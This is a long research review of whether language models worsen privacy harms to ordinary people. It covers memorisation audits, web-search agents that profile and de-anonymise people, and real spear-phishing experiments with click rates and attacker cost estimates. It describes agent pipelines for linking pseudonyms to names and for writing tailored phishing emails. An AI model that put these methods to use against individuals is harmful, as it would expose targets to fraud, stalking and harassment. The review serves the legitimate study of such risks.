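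The same reasoning applies to sex or gender, where g is very high. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that Genderize.io, which looks up first names in a database, is right for 98% of English names. GPT-4o's 94% is no better, although the participants' names came from many languages. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), Haiku and Gemini matched the majority gender for 94–96% of the clearly gendered names they labelled, and did little better than chance on ambiguous ones. For a date of birth, g is less than 1 in 35,000, so GPT-4o's two correct dates out of 44 might reflect real memory, unless those participants accepted an incomplete date.

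A high score in the audit can mean little. GPT-4o was right about "number of people killed" for 7 of the 8 people who tested it, but the usual answer is zero. The paper's main finding is that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 features. Those 11 include "number of people killed" and "awards received", for which GPT-4o gave two right answers out of three.

Other comparisons in the audit also suggest that much of the models' accuracy came from guessing based on names rather than from memory of individuals. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common ones (50.0%). If memory of individuals had mattered more, people with rare names should have had the higher accuracy, since a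 model is less likely to confuse them with anyone else.

The best evidence that GPT-4o recalls facts about people rather than guessing them is that it was right about 60.8% of the features that participants had seen or put online and only 32.2% of the others. But the facts people most often post are also easy to guess. For example, 87% of those who tested sex or gender said theirs was online. Occupation is a better test because it is often online and hard to guess. Of the 30 people who chose it, 25 said their occupation was online, and GPT-4o got two right.

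Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing alone explains GPT-4o's accuracy. A model that gave the most common answer for everyone would be wrong about people with less common traits, but GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for participants with blue eyes and for lesbian and gay participants. They call this analysis exploratory because some groups were very small, and they accept that names may have provided clues, since a Scandinavian name, for example, makes blue eyes more likely.

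The two-character hint also weakens this evidence. "Bl" is enough to suggest "blue" as an eye colour and "fe" to reveal "female", but "bo" fits many occupations. The random pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl" could appear only if it came from the participant's own answer. Adding random pairs also seems to have made little difference to how often the true answer came first. In a check on celebrities with Llama 3.1-8B, it did so in 53.0% of the test sentences with no random pairs and 53.5% with 20. The hint could therefore have raised accuracy for both rare and common traits when a feature has few possible values.

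In tests of both methods on those celebrities, the true sex or gender ranked first in about 6% of WikiMem's sentences and 54% of LMP2's. WikiMem's figure may be lower because it subtracts the score for similar names, which removes much of what a name reveals about gender, while LMP2 makes no such correction. This is a simpler explanation than safety training, which Staufer had suggested as a possible cause. The methods also use different hints, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

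Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues accept in a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026), that a correct answer alone cannot show where it came from. The model may have memorised a record, inferred the fact from clues, combined scattered details or relied on what is true of most people. They argue that attaching a claim to a named person can do harm in any of these cases, even if the claim is false.

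For amplification, however, the source matters, because a model that had lost every fact about Hanna would still make guesses based on her name. Some of these guesses are sensitive. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that models inferred people's self-reported race from names in Florida and North Carolina voter files with up to 84.7% accuracy, and religious sect from Lebanese voter records with 64.3% accuracy. Such guesses could help someone choose harassment victims by ethnicity or religion, but they would not help a fraudster write as if he knew Hanna.

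### How participants reacted

Participants considered 4% of the outputs a privacy violation and were unsure about another 9%. Even among correct answers, they considered only 5% a violation. The most common reaction was "neutral", at 68%, followed by confusion at 11%.

Yet 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct the personal data they generate. Some felt that their data belonged to them, some feared misuse, and one expected the data to be "riddled with errors". People can want control over a system without objecting to a particular answer, such as one about their eye colour.

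The features that participants in the audit chose to test probably explain much of their calm reaction. In an earlier survey by Staufer and Morehouse, 155 EU residents said they would worry most if a model produced their phone number, residence or medical condition. But fewer than 3% of the audit's participants tested a phone number or a medical condition. The audit therefore measured reactions mainly to facts that people were comfortable testing, and it does not show how they would react to an accurate answer about an illness.

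### Newer models

GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is several generations old. Staufer and Morehouse included GPT-5 and Grok-3 in their tests on celebrities and invented names, but not in the study of ordinary people. Audits that test 2026 models on private individuals' names are hard to find.

The closest evidence is an experiment on famous names in *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026). Wang and Song asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna whether they recognised 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages, and also tested them on made-up names. The models recognised 93–99% of the real people. Gemini and GPT also claimed to know a specific person for 14–20% of the made-up names, despite instructions not to guess.

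Models may have trouble telling a private individual's obscure name from an invented one. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that the more rarely a subject appears in a model's training data, the more likely the model is to make things up about it.

A model may also confuse a private individual with a celebrity of the same name. Wang and Song gave the models short texts that described ordinary people with a celebrity's name but didn't mention their work, and told the models to use only the text. GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the person the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the same text used a made-up name. Adding a sentence saying that the person might merely share a famous name removed the effect.

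Newer models may, however, have memorized more about people with a modest public presence, as Kimi K3's results in *AgentDoxx* suggest. LMP2 also limited GPT-4o to ten tokens per answer, too few to recall facts by reasoning step by step. It supplied only a name, but an attacker often also knows the target's town or employer, which could help a model distinguish people with the same name.

GPT-4o's result of 2 occupations out of 30 is therefore weak evidence of what a 2026 model would recall. An attacker with a search tool also relies less on what the model recalls. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), web-searching agents started with only the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists, and 79–93% of the facts the agents collected were correct. These scientists have far more information about them online than Hanna does.

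## Models with web search compared with models without it

Audits of a model's memory leave out web search, which most attackers would probably try first. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) compared the same models on the same tasks with and without web access. Web access helped with nearly every task, although its effect on phishing emails was small and uncertain.

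Kim and colleagues tested the versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash available in July 2024. They tested each model alone, then with a Google search tool that returned only the short extract under each result, and then with a browsing tool that could also open pages and follow links.

### Contact details

In the first task, Kim and colleagues gave the models the names of ten leading universities and asked them to list the computer science professors at each one, then give their email addresses, phone numbers, offices and personal web pages. They asked for each person's details five times and counted a detail as found if any of the five answers matched what was online. This rule makes a model without search look more reliable than it is, because its five answers may all differ and only one has to match.

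With browsing, GPT-4o listed 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Claude listed 612 and found email addresses for 94.6%. Search without browsing worked less well for offices and phone numbers, because the extracts often mixed up the details of several professors. GPT-4o found the least when it had neither tool.

Listing names was an exception, because Claude named more real computer science professors from memory than with browsing. Without browsing, it produced 1,384 names, of which 795 belonged to real computer science professors and 589 were wrong.

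Students resemble private individuals more closely than professors do. Kim and colleagues picked 50 of the professors and asked the models who was studying in their research groups. Without search, the models mostly invented names, and they did little better with search extracts. Browsing worked well because many groups list their students on a page that an agent can reach by following a link or two. More than 90% of the names Claude gave were correct, and it found more than 90% of the students on the pages used for checking. The search version took about nine seconds and cost about two cents per person to collect contact details.

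Gemini refused to collect contact details in any of the three set-ups.

### Impersonation posts

For the second task, the models wrote 500–700-word social media posts in the names of 50 of the professors. Each post endorsed one of two claims: that people should research AI, or that language models are highly secure against misuse. The models received only the professor's name and university and the claim. The table shows the share of posts judged authentic.

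| Model and claim | Alone | With search | With browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, research AI | 75.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, models are secure | 40.8% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| Claude, research AI | 65.3% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude, models are secure | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini, research AI | 22.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini, models are secure | 6.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The same three models judged the posts by majority vote and could look the professors up online, so they would tend to favour posts that contained details from the web. Human reviewers agreed with the models' judgements on more than 90% of a sample, but nobody compared the posts with genuine ones by the same professors. The percentages also leave out posts that a model refused to write.

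The scores in the "alone" column depend on the claim, so they don't reliably measure what the models remembered about the professors. Claude's score fell from 65.3% to 6.1% when only the claim changed. Claude probably got the higher score mostly because almost any computer science professor might recommend research on AI. Gemini sometimes left a blank for the professor's research area, which shows that it had no facts to use.

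### Emails rated by their recipients

For the third task, Kim and colleagues recruited 60 people (33 academic researchers and 27 employees of other organisations). Given only each person's work email address, Claude and GPT-4o wrote each of them seven emails containing a link. Gemini refused. The participants read the emails in a survey and said what they would do if they received them, so the figures below reflect stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

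| Email | Would click, model alone | Would click, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, general purpose | 13 of 60 (21.67%) | 16 of 60 (26.67%) |
| GPT-4o, general purpose | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Claude, request to update a login | not tested | 20 of 60 (33.33%) |
| GPT-4o, request to update a login | not tested | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude, general purpose, sender from another organisation | not tested | 28 of 60 (46.67%) |

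According to the paper's abstract, the agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%, but that figure is the whole click rate for the email in the last row, not the increase. Claude had web search for both of its general-purpose emails in the right-hand column, so search cannot explain why one did so much better than the other. The two emails differed in the sender's organisation. Kim and colleagues suggest that people are less familiar with the addresses other organisations use, which makes a false one harder to spot.

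Only the first two rows show the effect of search. With search, 3 more people clicked for Claude and 6 more for GPT-4o. With 60 participants, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 13 to 15 percentage points, so either gain could be due to chance.

The results for the two groups suggest why the gain was small. Kim and colleagues' ratios imply that search raised Claude's total from 8 to 11 among the academics and left it at 5 among the other employees. Up to 41% of the other employees said that nothing in a search-based email matched them, compared with at most 12% of the academics. Emails that matched a recipient's specific expertise seemed more authentic, and universities publish people's expertise far more often than companies do. An agent with only Hanna Brandt's email address might find her staff page, but it might also write to her about someone else's work.

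### Recalled facts and gathered facts

These comparisons all measure what search adds to a model that still has whatever it learned about the targets in training. They don't measure amplification, because Kim and colleagues did not test a model with those facts removed. The professors in their study are also much better documented than most people, and models have improved greatly since 2024 at recalling facts and using search.

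*Profiling for Pennies* comes somewhat closer to isolating what models remember. It tested what five models knew about its 30 computer scientists without search. Reviewers counted a fact as correct only if it was true and clearly about the right person. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, got nothing right. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 7% right and refused 70% of the requests. With search, 71% of GPT-4o's facts were correct, and 92% were correct when it also used step-by-step reasoning.

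Some systems gained very little from search. DeepSeek V3 went from 0% to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 4% even with reasoning. Web search helps an attacker only if it finds the right pages and the model reads them correctly.

The researchers also profiled 30 volunteers from a range of occupations with their own agent, IcebergExplorer, which uses each new fact to plan its next search. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. One volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants revealed a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income, none of which appeared on any single page.

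The volunteers then compared job offers, product recommendations and post titles that a model had tailored to them. In blind tests, they preferred those based on IcebergExplorer's profile to those written without a profile 87–90% of the time, and to those based on a profile that a model had recalled without search 90–97% of the time. The recalled profiles therefore seem to have been no more useful than no profile, and possibly worse, as one would expect if most of their contents were invented. The comparison is indirect and involves only 30 people, but it is the nearest available measure of what a model's memory alone contributes to a tailored message.

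### Guessing facts from a person's own writing

A model can infer a personal attribute without remembering anything about the person or finding a page that states the fact. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough test of this with large language models. In one example, a Reddit user wrote about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

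Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled each writer's age, sex, location, income, education, occupation, birthplace and relationship status where they could infer them. The best of nine models matched the label with its first guess about 85% of the time, and with one of its first three guesses about 95% of the time. The model cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling. The labels were the researchers' own readings of the comments, so these figures measure how often the model agreed with careful human readers, not how often it was right about the writers.

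They also checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found only a few common links and quotations. The models needed general knowledge, such as where people make hook turns, so removing every fact about an individual from the weights would not remove this ability.

Later tests have largely confirmed the result. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran the 2023 method with GPT-4o in *GraphProfiler*. The method correctly inferred 88.7% of the attributes of 269 invented people, and 92.1% of the ages and sexes of 208 real Reddit users. Age ranges that contained the true age counted as correct. AutoProfiler did much worse in their test than its makers had reported. It scored 57.0% on the real users, mainly because it failed to finish profiling about a third of them, who tended to have very long Reddit histories.

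The clues tend to be concentrated in a few posts. Khan and colleagues' system typically cited about 3% of a person's posts as evidence for a guess. Given only those posts, GPT-4o guessed 51.9% of the real users' attributes correctly, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. If Hanna has written 300 forum posts, around nine of them may contain most of the clues about her.

Such guesses can still be badly wrong for people whose writing is not typical of their group. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models misjudged the age of writers whose style did not fit their age, and were overconfident. The test used only three texts, all chosen to contradict age stereotypes, so it shows that the error occurs but not how common it is.

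### Linking pseudonyms to names

Knowing that a forum user is a bookkeeper in a certain region is of limited use to an attacker who wants to write to her. He also needs her name. Researchers describe success at finding it with two measures:

precision = correct names ÷ all names given

recall = correct names ÷ all people the attacker could have named

An attacker who makes only safe guesses has high precision and low recall. Low precision is also dangerous, because harassers may go after someone who merely resembles their target.

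*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested whether an agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers gave the agent a summary of each user's posts, with names and links removed. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly (67% recall at 90% precision), at a cost of $1–4 per person. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was 25–52% and precision was 72–90%.

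A stalker would work in the other direction, from a known person to a hidden account. The same researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts without using the web. A model summarised each account, and a program picked the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile. A second model chose the best match or none, and a third rated how likely the match was to be right. Accepting only the highest-rated matches gave 45.1% recall at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% recall for an older statistical method.

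Memory could have contributed, since the models had probably trained on Hacker News. The researchers doubt that memory explains the result, because more step-by-step reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, and because they suspect that LinkedIn profiles are not in the training data. But Calderon and colleagues showed that more reasoning can also help models retrieve memorised facts, which weakens the first argument.

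All of these users had linked their own accounts, and people who do that probably reveal more than people who are hiding. Users who write more are also easier to match. When the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

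Precision also depends on how many of the people under examination have anything to match. Let π be the share who do. If the attacker names a fraction t of them correctly and a fraction w incorrectly, and wrongly names a fraction f of everyone else, then:

precision = πt ÷ (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose t is 50%, w is 2% and f is 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 96%. If only one person in a hundred has one, precision falls to about 33%, because most of the people the attacker names have no match. The researchers estimate that a cautious attack would still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match. But they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, and the estimate requires that none of these produced a wrong name. Even if none did, the true false-naming rate could still be 6 in 10,000, and at that rate nearly all the names would be wrong.

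In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined records that people had not written for an audience. They gave GPT-5 two slightly altered film ratings from one person and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users, without web access. It succeeded 79.2% of the time. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, about the same as a purpose-built statistical method. The files contained everything the models needed, so they could link the records without search and with little or no help from memory.

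Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories from the logs that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006. In ten cases, the agent proposed a specific person whom the researchers could confirm from public records. AOL's customers were mostly ordinary people, so this test is more relevant to private individuals than most of the evidence. But the researchers had selected the 40 histories from about 1.6 million because the searches in them kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The ten cases therefore show that such identification is possible, but not how often it would work.

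In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with the names removed. The interviewees included 125 scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. The researchers who ran the Hacker News and Reddit tests described above also tried their agent on 33 of the scientists, and judged that it named 9 correctly and 2 incorrectly.

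Across all 1,250 interviews, the rates are far lower. Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up in repeated runs, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 (4.2%) with verifiable evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities, so some of these matches may be wrong, and the attacks may have missed other people who could be identified. Still, the agents would probably not have identified a bookkeeper who gave such an interview.

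### Whether search makes the weights irrelevant

Most of what a model has learned about a private individual came from web pages. If those pages still exist, a model with web search can fetch them, read the exact details and give the attacker a source to check. If the facts were removed from the weights, the attacker would then only have to spend a few cents and wait a short time to get them. If this argument is right, knowledge in the weights adds almost nothing to the harms considered here.

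Wen and Li's results give some support to the view that memory adds little that search cannot replace. Their five best set-ups were almost equally successful, although they relied on memory to very different degrees. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash typed the right name before search had supplied it about as often as they found it in the results. GPT-5.6 Terra and two Gemini models found it in the results three to five times as often as they typed it first. If memory added much, we would expect Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash to have done better than the other three. However, the models may differ in how well they search, and a model can recall someone without typing the name.

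Wen and Li, by contrast, stress that blocking the web would leave Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash with about half of their successes. Both points can be true if either memory or web search is often enough by itself. Memory therefore matters more when something prevents the attacker from searching, which might happen in four situations.

*Profiling for Pennies* points out that archives, caches and mirror sites often keep old versions of deleted pages, so search can often still find them. When search can't find a deleted page, the model's weights probably don't retain much of it either, because models mainly retain text that appeared many times, and text with many copies is the least likely to disappear completely. If the choir took down its newsletters and no archive had them, Hanna's role as treasurer would most likely be missing from both the search results and the weights.

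A model trained before pages about a person were taken down would keep whatever it had learned from them. This matters most for people who once received a burst of attention and later had the coverage removed, such as the victim of a crime that many newspapers reported. Removal can succeed, as it did when the volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* used their audit reports to get some pages taken down, along with the copies on other sites.

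*AgentDoxx* roughly illustrates how a model might retain information from deleted pages. Wen and Li's subjects had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, and the researchers removed that forum's pages from all search results. A model could have trained on those posts and remembered information that search could no longer find, as it could after a deletion. This may explain how models identified some of the speakers without search. For the same reason, the experiment may exaggerate how much memory adds when search can reach everything.

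*Profiling for Pennies* describes common names as a real obstacle for search, and a fact in a model's memory could help an agent choose the right person. But an attacker who is after a particular Hanna Brandt usually knows her town or employer already and can easily add it to the query. A model's memory is also unreliable here, since it may confuse her with a better-known namesake, as Wang and Song's experiment showed.

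An attacker may want to run a downloaded model offline, where no company can monitor it or switch it off. He can still look up his target in a browser and paste in the results. If he relies only on what the model learned in training, he gets fewer answers he can trust. Kimi K3 made a confident identification in 39.4% of Wen and Li's interviews when it had search and in 12.3% when it didn't, and more than 90% of its confident answers were right in both cases. DeepSeek-V4 Flash stayed confident without search but became unreliable, and the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%.

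Models are cheaper to run without web search. Kimi K3 processed about 59,000 tokens per interview with search and 9,000 without. Someone screening a million names might therefore start with a model without search, but most of what it returned about people with little web presence would be invented.

Finally, searching leaves a record. Search companies can log queries, and *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines how outside websites can observe an agent's visits and infer what its user asked and what kind of person the user is. A man under a court order to stay away from his former partner has good reason to avoid leaving such a record, and a downloaded model would let him ask for her address in complete privacy. Search is a poorer substitute for the model here than in the other three situations because it cannot offer the same secrecy. However, the model may give him a stranger's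 address or an invented one, and he cannot check it online without leaving the record he wanted to avoid.

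## Phishing experiments on real recipients

In Kim and colleagues' survey, people only said what they would do with an email. Three other studies sent test phishing emails to real inboxes and counted the clicks. In all three, emails that a model had tailored using a web search got more clicks than generic ones. The gain is probably smaller than the headline figures, and very little of it can have come from facts in the models' weights.

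### An experiment with 101 volunteers

For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work at sign-up and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

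The control group received a lightly edited spam email, and the second group received an email the researchers wrote using published advice on persuasion. For the third group, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but the researchers could correct them before sending.

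| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edited spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The agent's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little about them, and in 4% it described someone else. The agent started from the affiliation and field the volunteers had given, which made the task easier.

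The automated emails beat the control by 42 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The difference is therefore real, but factors other than personal details could explain part of it. The control email asked recipients to pay for a research workshop, and the researchers had toned down its text until email services stopped blocking it. The automated emails were better written, made more attractive offers and used persuasion techniques such as deadlines.

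Everyone in the human experts' group received the same email, which invited students from any field to join research projects. The experts had looked up nothing about the individual recipients, yet the email got as many clicks as those based on web profiles. This suggests that knowing the group was enough when the recipients were university students and researchers. Heiding and colleagues expect such an email to do badly with a more varied audience, and it would certainly not work on Hanna Brandt.

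A formatting mistake makes this comparison less exact. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered all the remaining text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as intended. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance.

Personal details probably helped somewhat. When the researchers asked the volunteers why they had trusted or distrusted the email, about 40% of those in the two automated groups mentioned the personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

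Click rates above 50% are unlikely among people who have not signed up for anything. These volunteers were expecting emails based on what they had told the researchers, so a message about their field would not have seemed strange. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), notes that only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, and suggests that the true rates might be even higher. However, the researchers counted a click as activity, and 44 of the 60 had clicked, so the figure is little help in estimating how many of the others saw the email and ignored it.

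### An experiment with 7,741 university employees

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested people who had not volunteered, as part of compulsory phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They first searched the web for the email addresses of all 7,741 employees and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 received automatically personalised emails, 100 received emails that a researcher had personalised by hand, and 600 received generic emails as controls. The other 3,731 employees also received generic emails.

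A week before the first emails went out, the university told its staff about the training and asked them to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered the click rates. It also exempted the sending server from its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

Better filters may be possible. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, and it flagged all 51 of the automated phishing emails from their experiment. It flagged none of 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is so small that the true false alarm rate could be as high as 18%, which is too high for a usable filter.

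Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0% for the automated personalised emails and 3.9% for the generic ones. They conclude that personalisation "almost triples" the rate, although their appendix allows a fairer comparison.

The 10.0% rate for personalised emails is 330 clicks divided by 3,310 emails sent, whereas the 3.9% rate is a share of delivered emails only. As a share of delivered emails, the personalised rate is 10.4%.

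A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email went to different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, but 85% of the generic emails went to people who had none. People without public information clicked less, perhaps because more of them had inactive accounts. The 600 controls avoid this problem because the researchers picked them at random from the people with public information.

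| Email and recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, to people with public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic, to people without public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

Automated personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% in the matched controls to 10.4%, an increase of 4.5 points with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The personalised rate was about 1.8 times the control rate, rather than nearly three times.

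Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the emails also used different pretexts. One generic email asked people to reset their password for a file-sharing service, much like the messages in the university's earlier training. The other invited them to take a survey about internal communication. The personalised emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, and a model chose a sender to suit each recipient.

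The choice of story can shift the click rate by a few percentage points. Among the matched controls, 6.8% clicked on the survey invitation and 4.9% on the password email. Two password emails in the university's 2024 training had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. Compared with the survey invitation alone, personalisation raised the click rate by only 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.2, so the true gain could be close to zero. A cleaner test would be to send the same conference invitation with and without personal details.

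The emails written by hand did much better than the automated ones, although with a sample of 99, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the manual emails, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Because the researcher could use the same kind of public information and the same sender identities as the models, the advantage came mainly from choosing and using the facts better. But one expert's results may not be typical, and today's models write much better than the small ones in this experiment.

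### The cost of an extra click

To produce 4,010 personalised emails, Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on searches and used computing time that would cost about $100 to rent. This comes to about $0.03 per email. For 1,000 recipients, personalisation would cost $30 and, compared with the matched controls, produce about 45 extra clicks:

cost per extra click = $30 ÷ (104 − 59) ≈ $0.67

The paper's headline rates would give 61 extra clicks at $0.49 each. Given the margin of error on the matched comparison, the true cost per extra click is probably between $0.45 and $1.30.

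Personalising 1,000 emails by hand would take 117 hours at seven minutes each. The labour would cost about $4,000, or $22 per extra click, at the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use ($34.55 an hour). At their estimate of the world average wage ($2.25 an hour), each extra click would cost about $1.40. Automation therefore saves the most money for attackers whose labour is expensive.

The low cost also makes more people worth targeting. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to research people by hand as thoroughly as their agent did. Few thieves would have spent that long on the bookkeeper of a small veterinary practice, but at three cents per target they have little reason to exclude her.

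An attacker still has to turn clicks into money. Heiding and colleagues estimate the profit like this:

profit per recipient = click rate × share of clicks that pay × $136 − cost

The $136 is an industry estimate of the average gain from a successful phishing attack. The researchers found no good data on the share of clicks that earn the attacker money, so they used low, middle and high values from online marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%). The cost is about $0.09 per recipient, including a minute of the attacker's time at the world average wage. The attacker must also recover the cost of developing the software, which the researchers estimate at $16,120.

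| Share of clicks that pay | Recipients needed to break even at a 54% click rate | Recipients needed at a 10.4% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 66,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never breaks even |

The middle column contains Heiding and colleagues' results, and the last column applies the same formula to Czybik and colleagues' click rate. Automated phishing can still be profitable at this lower rate, but the attacker needs either far more targets or a larger gain from each victim.

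### Where the facts came from

Czybik and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. One model extracted information about the target from the first five pages the search returned. Another condensed it into a profile, and a third chose a sender and wrote the email. The researchers had further trained the third model on emails to fictitious people, which could improve the format and style of its emails but not teach it anything about the targets.

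Models of this size rarely remember facts about ordinary people, as Luo and colleagues found for contact details. Czybik and colleagues did not test their models without search, so they cannot rule out that a model occasionally recalled something about a well-known professor. But the attack did not depend on such recall, because every profile started from web pages.

The experiment therefore comes close to measuring one half of amplification, which is how often an attacker succeeds using search and a model with no facts about the targets in its weights. The click rate was 10.4%. No study has measured the other half by repeating the attack with a model that differs only in having those facts in its weights.

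Such a model might do better, since the hand-written emails show that a higher rate was possible. But the person who wrote those emails also relied on public web pages. The models mainly needed to use the facts that search could already supply better to get from 10% to 24%. As models improve, automated phishing will probably become more effective even if they remember nothing about private individuals.

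Heiding and colleagues used larger models, which may have memorized something about a few of the volunteers. However, memory is unlikely to have contributed much. Their agent, which ran on GPT-4o, searched the web for each person, and in *Profiling for Pennies*, GPT-4o got nothing right from memory about the study's 30 computer scientists.

An attacker would not save much money either if the model had already memorized everything in the profiles. He could skip the searches, the page reading and the profile writing, which cost about $79 of the $120 in Czybik and colleagues' experiment. That would save him at most about $20 per 1,000 recipients.

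The search found nothing about 48% of employees, and for them, what the model learned in training could matter more. But someone whose email address leads to no web pages probably appears in little training text too. A more persistent attacker could also search by name or read more than five results.

### More information, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written. They expected more clicks from people with longer profiles, but those with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. The matched controls provide a baseline for each group when the two kinds of generic email are combined.

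| Profile | Personalised email | Generic email | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 7.2 points |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 5.4 points |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 0.9 points |

For people with long profiles, personalised emails did little better than generic ones. The margin of error on the difference is 3.6 points, so a modest benefit is still possible.

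The researchers attribute this to the models making poor use of long profiles. A model given little information tended to repeat the few facts it had, which kept the email short and specific. When the profile was longer, the model paraphrased and included less that was specific to the person, so the email became vaguer. As evidence, the researchers measured how many words the web text, the profile and the email had in common.

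The first measurement fits the explanation well, since short profiles stayed much closer to the wording of the web pages than long ones did. The evidence from the emails is weaker. Typically, 18% of the words in a short or medium profile reappeared in the email, compared with 17% for a long profile. This small difference can hardly explain why the click rate halved, and because a long profile has more words, 17% of it could well amount to more shared words.

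The recipients' jobs could be another reason. The longest profiles probably belonged mostly to professors and other established researchers, who have publications and personal pages. These researchers receive many dubious invitations to conferences and collaborations, which were common topics of the personalised emails. A secretary or technician may see fewer such invitations and be less suspicious. Czybik and colleagues had no demographic data and recorded clicks anonymously, so they could not check this.

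General caution is a less likely explanation. If people with long profiles were warier of all phishing, they should also have clicked less on the generic emails, but they clicked at the same rate as people with short profiles. However, the control groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

Long profiles may also have contained more mistakes. The researchers sorted people by the length of the model's text, not by how much was truly known about them. They also noticed that the models sometimes blended people with similar names. A profile that combines two people would tend to be longer and would put wrong details in the email.

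To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the amount of information at random. Francia and colleagues did something similar in their survey. The share of respondents who said they would open the link was 31.9% when GPT-4o had only the workplace, about 36% at the two middle levels of information, and 43.0% when it also had a coworker's name and a shared project. Only the highest level was clearly more effective than the lowest.

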